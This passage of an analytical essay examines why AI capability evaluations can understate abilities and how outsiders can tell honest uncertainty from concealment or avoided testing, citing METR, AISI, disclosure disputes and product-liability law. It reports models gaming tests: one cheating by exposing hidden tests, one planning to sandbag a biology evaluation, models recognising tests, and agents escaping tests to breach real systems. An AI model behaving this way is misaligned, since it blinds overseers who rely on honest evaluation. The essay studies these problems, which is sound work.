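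Developers can misjudge their models in the same way. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its staff were "puzzled" by Sol's low scores, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it became too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a difference in the same direction.

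OpenAI's staff investigated because the score was embarrassing. They would have had less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, since such a score allows a company to release a model with fewer safeguards. A developer that examines only its disappointing results will tend to find mistakes that understate useful abilities but miss those that understate dangerous abilities.

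It is also hard to predict when the harness will affect scores. In January, METR (2026) compared five models on the same tasks using its old and new testing software. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software, and METR could say only that "for some reason" its scaffold had drawn out slightly stronger performance. When METR ran three models on a newer set of tasks, the difference between the old and new software was very small.

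### Refusals, further training and time

A model that refuses to write malicious code will fail a hacking test whether or not it could have written the code. Testers who want to measure ability therefore need a version without the safeguards. AISI, for example, tested versions of OpenAI's models that lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. A developer that tests only the public version learns how the model behaves with its safeguards, and may be surprised by what the model can do when a user gets around them.

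Further training can also change the result. Suppose a model can't operate a laboratory robot because it has never seen the robot's commands. A researcher trains it on 200 worked examples, and it then runs the robot without difficulty. The training may have taught the model a new skill, or only the format for using a skill it already had. For someone assessing the risk, the difference hardly matters if outsiders could do the same training, which they could do easily if the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can try some likely kinds of training before release but cannot try every set of examples that someone might use later.

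A time limit on testing can hide an ability completely. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures. The exact formula would then have given an upper limit of 22% for the model's success rate, which would have been correct for five-hour attempts but far too low for a hacker willing to leave the model running overnight.

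### Tests that are too short or too easy

If a model passes every test, the tests are too easy to measure the limit of what it can do. This has become a practical problem for METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to predict how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually works much faster.

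When METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR described the result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks," according to The Decoder, and now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more. It estimated the rest.

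ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much this uncertainty about human times affects the results. Accounting for it widened the margins of error around models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the estimate of how quickly horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not check for one possible bias, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Still, it suggests that testers may know more about how fast models are improving than about what any one model can do.

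GPT-5.6 Sol caused METR a different problem, because the model often cheated. In some tasks it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

- *Counting cheating as failure*, which is METR's normal method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
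- *Discarding the attempts that involved cheating* gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- *Counting cheating as success* gave more than 270 hours.

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can make the model look too weak, because the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out, though the cheating may show some skill at hacking. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

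METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under assessment. A tester can therefore have grounds for a limited conclusion even when it is very unsure of a number.

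Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates he derived from general capability scores and METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while real work is messier. The company figures are good evidence of what models usually achieve but weaker evidence of the most they can do, since a researcher with a routine job to finish doesn't normally spend days building the best possible harness for it.

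### Models that recognise tests

The failures described so far happened because testers didn't give the model a suitable task, tool or time limit. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the car to a cleaner mode. People at Volkswagen knew about this because the company had programmed it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that AI models could acquire such behaviour without anyone intending it.

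Digital organisms, for example, are small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Researchers wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked the copying rate in test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. They didn't have to understand the test, because the researchers were in effect selecting for programs that did well in it. Training that rewards an AI model for passing tests might have a similar effect, and the developer would then be as badly informed as everyone else.

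*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test. In one evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read documentation stating that high scores in biology would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then suggested that the situation was probably a test of its behaviour, and it answered correctly. This is only one case, and the setting was artificial.

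Kovařík and colleagues also work through the statistics for an imaginary coding assistant. Its developer thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or bad. A bad model would sabotage 1% of users' coding tasks, independently of one another. The developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no sabotage. A bad model would have only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing them all, so the odds that this one is bad fall below one in 20,000. But if a bad model could recognise every test and behave well in it, it would pass all 1,000 as reliably as a sound one. The odds would then stay even, however many more tests the developer ran.

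That example is about how a model tends to behave, but the same reasoning applies to an ability it doesn't display in tests. Current models show some signs of recognising evaluations. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that the new models did slightly worse on some biology tests and worries that sandbagging could be the reason. The drop could equally be chance or a real decline, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

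GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

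### Doubt that more testing would remove

More testing would remove many of these doubts, often at little expense. A developer can run the model for a day instead of five hours, try several harnesses, make 300 attempts instead of six, and commission harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR commissioned harder tasks in November, including much longer ones and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff did not find any of the models' evaluations useful, so these tasks at least were not too easy. But such capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

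Developers also have doubts that no current method can remove. Testers can check only for dangers they think of, and they can't try a harness or training technique that hasn't been invented yet. If a model can recognise tests, a good result may reflect its behaviour under testing more than its capabilities. Better research may eventually reduce these doubts, but it won't be available to a developer that must decide this month whether to release a model.

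Access to everything the developer has may not be enough either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw confidential evidence, but its researchers and Anthropic's both remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. METR told readers both that nobody had some of the relevant facts and that Anthropic was withholding others.

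Ignorance caused by the expense of testing falls between these cases. With enough money, a tester could try one attack 30,000 times, but could not do the same for every attack on every kind of network. Wagner's example of the six million rodents relies on similar arithmetic. But a developer that could have extended a hacking test overnight for a few hundred dollars can hardly call its ignorance of the result genuine uncertainty.

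Any claim that a question is unanswerable should include a date, because the question may become answerable later. OpenAI's staff did not know how well Sol could play the ARC games until they changed two settings, and in early 2026 METR could not measure long horizons with the tasks it had. Nelson accuses AI companies of presenting preventable ignorance as unavoidable. One way to test that accusation is to ask which experiment would have helped with each thing a developer says it doesn't know, and whether the developer could have run it at the time.

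### What an honest report of uncertainty contains

A developer whose evaluations found no dangerous hacking ability could report the result honestly like this:

"We tested a version without safeguards on ten simulated networks. It made 300 attempts at each, with a code interpreter and a limit of 24 hours per attempt, and never succeeded. On each network, this is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. We did not try further training. In some runs, its reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. We therefore cannot rule out that it could break into networks like these."

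Readers can now disagree with the developer. A specialist might point out that hackers would use a better tool, and a regulator might ask for a test with further training. If the developer publishes its report months late, or not at all, outsiders can't raise such objections before people start using the model. The report should also describe any cheating and how the testers scored it, as METR did for Sol.

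Nobody can rule out everything, so a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" an ability is informative when it names the ability, explains why its evidence is inconclusive and acts on the possibility. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore added precautionary measures against such misuse and against theft of the model. It also limited its claim by saying that Opus 4 did not need the company's next level of protection and that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need these measures.

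A developer that says this may still be wrong about the danger, or may exaggerate it to make its product seem powerful. Safeguards make the statement more credible because they cost money and can get in the way of legitimate users. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for more precise ways of measuring AI risk, partly so that developers will not need such large safety margins. Until such methods exist, a developer with an inconclusive test can leave a margin by treating the model as though it had the ability and applying safeguards.

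On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly said it could not rule out that the model would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger levels in its safety framework. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

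This sequence is what one would expect if OpenAI was genuinely uncertain in early August and then learned more, but it would look the same from outside if its staff were already nearly sure and the company chose a softer phrase. The dates of the test results, and what staff wrote about them at the time, would help distinguish the two. In either case, OpenAI could not honestly have kept saying "cannot rule out" after concluding that Astra had reached the threshold, because the phrase would then have been a half-truth.

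## How outsiders can tell the three apart, tested on AI releases of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders cannot tell how sure a company's staff are from a phrase like "cannot rule out." To classify the company, a regulator needs evidence that is common when companies hide or avoid results and rare when they are honestly unsure.

Suppose the regulator finds a memo cancelling the heater company's fire test. Suppose also that eight in ten companies that feared the answer would leave such a memo, compared with one in ten that had honest reasons for not testing. The memo then multiplies the odds that the company was avoiding the answer by eight. The lack of a published test report changes the odds much less, because companies fail to publish for many reasons.

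Five kinds of evidence can help, though each has an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Condition it points to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A record that someone cancelled or narrowed a hazard test | Strategic ignorance | The money ran out, or another test already answered the question |
| Much effort on advertised abilities, little on hazardous ones | Strategic ignorance | Hazard tests are harder to build and may need secure facilities |
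| No sign of a test that the developer used to run, or that its peers run | Strategic ignorance, or concealment if the developer ran the test and withheld the result | The model is weaker than one the developer has already tested |
| Promised results that do not appear | Concealment | Staff are still checking them or removing details that would help criminals |
| A later independent test that finds an unreported ability | Concealment or strategic ignorance | The later testers had a better method |

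A record of a cancelled test is usually the strongest of these, but the company keeps it in its own files. Employees can disclose such records if they feel safe doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Outsiders therefore must rely mainly on what developers publish, what they leave out and what other people find later.

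### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. Pro costs much more to use and takes longer over each task. OpenAI advertised Pro's scores on general tests of ability, but Mahajan and a co-author found no published safety tests of it (*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, 2026). They thought Pro was probably the best system in the world at several risky kinds of work, including biological research. They would have bet "significant money" that OpenAI had tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking internally, but they had no direct evidence of what internal testing OpenAI had done.

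After readers objected, the critics added a correction that weakens the charge that OpenAI had measured what it wanted to sell and neglected the hazards. OpenAI's Pro products had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro, and Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to be the Thinking model with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. One reader suggested that OpenAI saw no need for separate tests because its tests of the underlying model should already show that the model is safe even if a malicious user builds similar software around it.

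That reply is only as reliable as the tests of the underlying model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution when it sees one. With ten attempts, its chance of success rises to 97%. A test that allowed one attempt would be a poor guide to what a product that makes ten attempts can do.

OpenAI knew about this effect. In the GPT-5 system card, it said it measured the Pro version on biology because running several attempts side by side can raise a model's scores in some tests, and because GPT-5 was already close to "High", the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels. Mahajan and the co-author found a similar effect when they accidentally ran a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version. They spent $6,000 and noticed a considerable improvement. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card of its own either.

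So OpenAI seems to have departed from its practice with GPT-5, for which it had given a good reason. But according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology. If it treated GPT-5.4 the same way, it was already applying the safeguards for High, and a somewhat better score from Pro would have changed nothing unless it came near the Critical level. The critics themselves thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards.

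The public evidence fits at least three accounts. OpenAI may have tested Pro and withheld the results, skipped the tests because it did not want the results, or reasonably decided that its tests of Thinking were enough. It could rule out some of these by stating whether it tested Pro for hazards and how many attempts it allowed Thinking in the biology tests.

### Late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

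Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. In July 2023, the company had promised the White House to publish a report on every major new model more powerful than the current best, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found no such report for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9 April. A week earlier, a spokesperson had told them that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming".

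If that was true, Google had results it had not yet published, so it was not ignorant. Whether this was concealment depends partly on whether a voluntary promise creates an obligation to the public. Google at least did not pretend that it had nothing to publish. Staff may have needed time to check the results, but Google chose the launch date and could have waited for the report. OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research weeks after the launch.

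Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below Google's warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but crossed its early-warning level for helping hackers. It did not reach the danger level itself. The public evidence does not show whether Google's staff already knew about the hacking result when they launched the model. If they did, they let people use the model for weeks without disclosing the result. If the result came later, the spokesperson's statement was still accurate about the earlier tests, but those tests had not produced the most important finding.

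Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. It had not joined the promise to the White House, but at a 2024 summit in Seoul it had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. Some critics concluded that xAI had done no safety testing. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied this and said it had run "dangerous capability evals". Hendrycks gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

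Some results appeared later. A Future of Life Institute comparison cites a Grok 4 model card whose file name is dated 20 August 2025, about five weeks after Nolan's article. The card covers biology, chemistry, hacking and deception. This supports Hendrycks and weakens the claim that xAI had avoided testing altogether.

But the card's date doesn't show when xAI ran the tests. If xAI had all the results in July, it withheld them during the weeks when people were first deciding whether to trust the model. If it ran some of the tests only after the criticism, it launched the model without knowing those results. A dated test log would show which happened, and xAI could easily produce one.

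### Developers that report no hazard tests

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on the main models of nine developers. For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, it found no mention of tests for hacking, automated AI research, deceptive behaviour or help with biological or chemical weapons. Z.ai indicated that the version of GLM-5 it released was the one used in its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of them. xAI reported several hazard tests of Grok 4.1 but none of its ability to do AI research, which a reviewer called one of the "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment.

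Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published results in most of these areas, so a developer that published none can hardly claim that nobody knows how to run the tests. But it may have run tests without reporting them, or have fewer staff to run them. The institute also found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address these risks, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai may not have seen such tests as part of their job. That explanation does not apply to Mistral, which is French.

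DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not return the institute's survey, which included questions about safety testing. This is weak evidence, since companies ignore surveys for many reasons, but the survey was an easy chance to mention any unpublished tests.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The Future of Life Institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it only as a benchmark result. Z.ai therefore knew something about its model's ability to help hackers and published it, but left readers to work out that the ability it was promoting could also be dangerous.

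Comparing a company with its competitors does not reveal a missing test when they all leave it out. None of the nine developers reported a *human uplift trial* of the model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. If cigarette companies did agree not to do certain research, comparing Philip Morris with its competitors would likewise have shown nothing unusual.

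Comparing a release with the developer's earlier ones can still help. Anthropic ran controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but ran none for its successor, Opus 4.7. It disclosed that it had used a narrower set of tests, which a company trying to hide a gap would be less likely to do. It had also found that Opus 4.7 did worse than another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, on two advanced biology tasks, so it may have had little to learn from another trial. Nothing public suggests that it feared the result.

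### Tests too weak to find anything

The chiropractor in *Musselman* asked a question that she had reason to know would get no real answer. An AI developer could do the same by choosing a test that cannot detect a dangerous improvement. Developers also choose weak tests by mistake, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the choice was deliberate.

OpenAI's o3 report of April 2025 included a multiple-choice virology test on solving problems with laboratory procedures, in which the model had to pick one answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports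 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure.

This later test shows that OpenAI's version missed a real difference, but not that OpenAI meant to miss it. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also told readers which version it had used and clearly explained how it had modified another biology test. The charge would be much stronger if an email showed that staff had tried the harder version, seen o3 pull ahead and gone back to the easier one.

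Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. A reader who sees only the improvement over earlier models may assume that the model is still far from expert level. Google might reply that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it could have included the scores and explained this.

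A more systematic check is to compare how hard a developer works to raise its model's scores on advertised abilities and on hazardous ones. If it gives the model tools and 30 attempts in a coding test, but no tools and one attempt in a biology test, it should explain why. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison properly. Reed and colleagues examined reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. None gave full details of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

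A lack of published detail about a company's tests does not prove that the company tested poorly. In a mid-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention that Google DeepMind's hazard tests used tools or repeated attempts. Its later comparison, which cites Google's model card and technical report, describes hacking tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could run its own code. Accusing Google of weak testing based on the earlier comparison would therefore have been at least partly wrong.

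A company can report a weak test honestly. Meta ran sensitive biological and chemical tests of its Muse Spark model on isolated computers, without outside tools, and described the results as a lower-bound estimate. The isolation kept dangerous material secure but probably lowered the scores. Meta disclosed this, so readers could allow for it.

### Reports on only the safeguarded model

A developer can also get a reassuring result by testing a model only with its safeguards on, because its refusals can be mistaken for inability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests both with and without safeguards, because either kind alone leaves out something important.

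They illustrated this with four older models. They first measured the models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests granted |
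|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were similar in their refusals, but o1 knew much more, so it would be more dangerous if a user got around its safeguards. GPT-4o was much readier to help than o1, which the chemistry scores alone would not show. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute for testing those versions, as a developer could.

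Bowen and colleagues found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model. Anthropic reported tests of versions of Claude that seldom refused, but no tests of its safeguards. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had listed tests by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI of versions with safeguards removed or reduced, but no such tests for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A developer that reports only on the safeguarded model could be in any of the three conditions. If it also tested the model without safeguards, got a worrying score and published only the refusals as evidence that the model lacks the ability, it is telling a half-truth. If it left the safeguards on because it did not want to know what the model could do without them, it is strategically ignorant. It may also have just wanted to know what its customers would encounter, in which case its report is accurate so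 long as it describes only the model's behaviour and not its ability.

### What outside testers can see

Independent testers could settle many of these questions if developers gave them enough access, but developers often don't. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before release, when they used to get weeks. Several testing groups may have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they cannot run large evaluations in time. The tests are also becoming expensive. The head of one testing company said a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

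Testers depend on the developer's goodwill as well. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute also counts as a limit on independence. If a tester who had two days, a usage cap and a reason not to offend the developer finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

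The developer may have imposed these limits without wanting a clean result. It may have given testers two days because a competitor was about to launch, or capped their use because it was short of computing power. Evidence that the developer expected two days to be too short to find anything, such as a memo, would point to strategic ignorance. So would a pattern of giving testers weeks with harmless models but only days with worrying ones. OpenAI was fairly open about one limit, telling the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

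Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Six American companies also signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that calls for independent assessments of their safety practices. By November OpenAI had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". How well such evaluators can tell the three conditions apart will depend on what they can read. They may find an ability that the developer missed just by using the model, and if they can also read test plans and staff messages, they may find out why the developer missed it.

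Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without special permission. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a tracker that collects independent tests of many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on one measure, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. These tests mostly measure how models behave, not the most they can do. A result like Gemini's shows that Google could have discovered the problem before release, but it doesn't show whether Google looked for it or what it found.

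### What developers knew about the incidents of 2026

Several AI models got out of their tests in 2026 and reached real computer systems. The dates help show what their developers knew. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without OpenAI's help. According to its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

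If that account is right, OpenAI did not conceal its role during the week after the attack, because it did not yet know about it. It would count as genuinely uncertain only if it had been making a reasonable attempt to monitor its agents. The agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so the company could presumably have found out sooner. But carelessness would explain the delay at least as well as avoidance would. To show avoidance, an investigator would need further evidence, for example that a manager switched off an alarm or told staff not to follow up a warning.

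Anthropic took longer to find out what its models had done. In July it discovered that they had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. It disclosed this on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time, less than a month after finding out. The months before the discovery are harder to classify. If nobody suspected that the tests were connected to real systems, Anthropic was ignorant by mistake. If an engineer noticed strange traffic in May and chose not to investigate, that would be strategic ignorance. If the engineer did investigate but told nobody outside the company, that would be concealment.

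The developers supplied these dates, and their employees may have known earlier than the company says it did. GM's staff knew about the faulty ignition switch long before the committee that could order a recall considered it. An outsider would want to see the first internal alert, who read it and what they did next.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, may be able to get this information. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. On 15 October, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies. The FTC confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

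Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC wants documents about incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives. The FTC could then compare what the companies knew with what they told customers, as courts did with the cigarette companies. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, claiming it had broken consumer protection laws.

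A subpoena demands evidence and proves nothing about either company. Investigators may find a record if staff wrote down a bad result or cancelled a test by email. But if a developer never planned the test, there may be no document to hand over, and whether it did anything wrong will depend on whether it had a duty to run one.

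## Legal duties to find out

A *duty to test* makes failing to test a breach in itself, so it applies even to companies that have no results to report. American courts have long imposed this duty on manufacturers, and European law requires test data before many chemicals can be sold. AI laws are less consistent. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, while California mostly requires developers to keep their own promises about testing.

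### What a manufacturer should have known

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from the late 1930s until 1968. He said he first learned that breathing the dust could make him seriously ill in 1969, when doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The manufacturers he sued argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court ruled for Borel and held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who must keep up with research and is presumed to know its findings. A medical witness said that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. The court said a manufacturer must also test its product, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". There was evidence that none of the companies had ever tested how asbestos affected insulation workers,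 or measured whether the workers breathed in more dust than health guidelines recommended.

Under this duty, someone whose house burned down needs to show only that a competent manufacturer would have run the fire test and found the hazard. They don't have to prove what the heater company's chief engineer believed and why he cancelled the test, which would be the hardest part of proving willful blindness. Lawyers call Borel's claim strict liability, but the court said the standard for a missing warning was essentially similar to negligence.

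The duty does not cover hazards that nobody could have found. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician who had worked near asbestos in a naval shipyard argued that manufacturers should pay for failing to warn him even if the danger was unknowable at the time. The California Supreme Court disagreed and let manufacturers present evidence that the science of the day could not have revealed the risk, because otherwise they would become virtual insurers of their products. Courts applying Hawaii law had refused to hear such evidence.

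The California rule separates strategic ignorance from genuine uncertainty fairly well. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could defend itself if no method available at release would have revealed a dangerous ability. Its defence would be much weaker if leaving an ordinary hacking test running overnight would have revealed the ability.

A court must also decide how much testing is enough. In negligence cases, American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a fire test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard. Fixing the hazard before launch would cost the company $10 million and prevent fires that would cost people $30 million, a net saving of $20 million. The test would therefore save $4 million on average, which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be careless. If the chance of a hazard were 2%, the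 test would save only $400,000 on average, and the company could reasonably skip it. The developer of a new AI model often has to run the test to learn what that chance is.

Liability of this kind usually arises only after someone is hurt. Many American courts treat a failure to test as part of a claim about a missing warning or a bad design, so a company that skips a test and injures nobody owes nothing. Even when someone is injured, the claim may come decades later. Borel learned of his illness about thirty years after his first exposure.

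The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product is defective. This helps against a company that is hiding a test result, but a company that cancelled the test has no result to withhold. Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the injured person suffered, so a statutory duty to test could make it easier for that person to win.

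### Chemicals and the burden of going first

Europe's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must generally register it and provide information about its properties before selling it. Larger tonnages require more information.

For forty years, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to justify each demand for tests, usually by finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. The EPA also had to find that existing data were inadequate. It therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests that would provide more. In the first three decades it required tests of only about 200 chemicals, out of tens of thousands on the market.

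In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before sale. But Congress did not adopt Europe's general rule that companies must supply a minimum set of data.

AI regulators can face a similar problem when they need facts about a model to show that a law covers it, but can't demand those facts until they have shown it. A rule like REACH would solve this by requiring the developer to provide the facts first. It would not guarantee good tests, since under REACH chemical companies compile their own registration files and the European Chemicals Agency checks only some of them in full.

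### What directors must try to learn

Company law also gives boards a duty to find out. In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching this duty, but they seldom win because they have to show bad faith, for example that the board never tried to set up a system or knowingly ignored its warnings.

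*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The directors answered that Blue Bell had to follow food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors needed a way to monitor it themselves.

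In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors and let shareholders pursue claims about the board's oversight of the 737 MAX's safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million.

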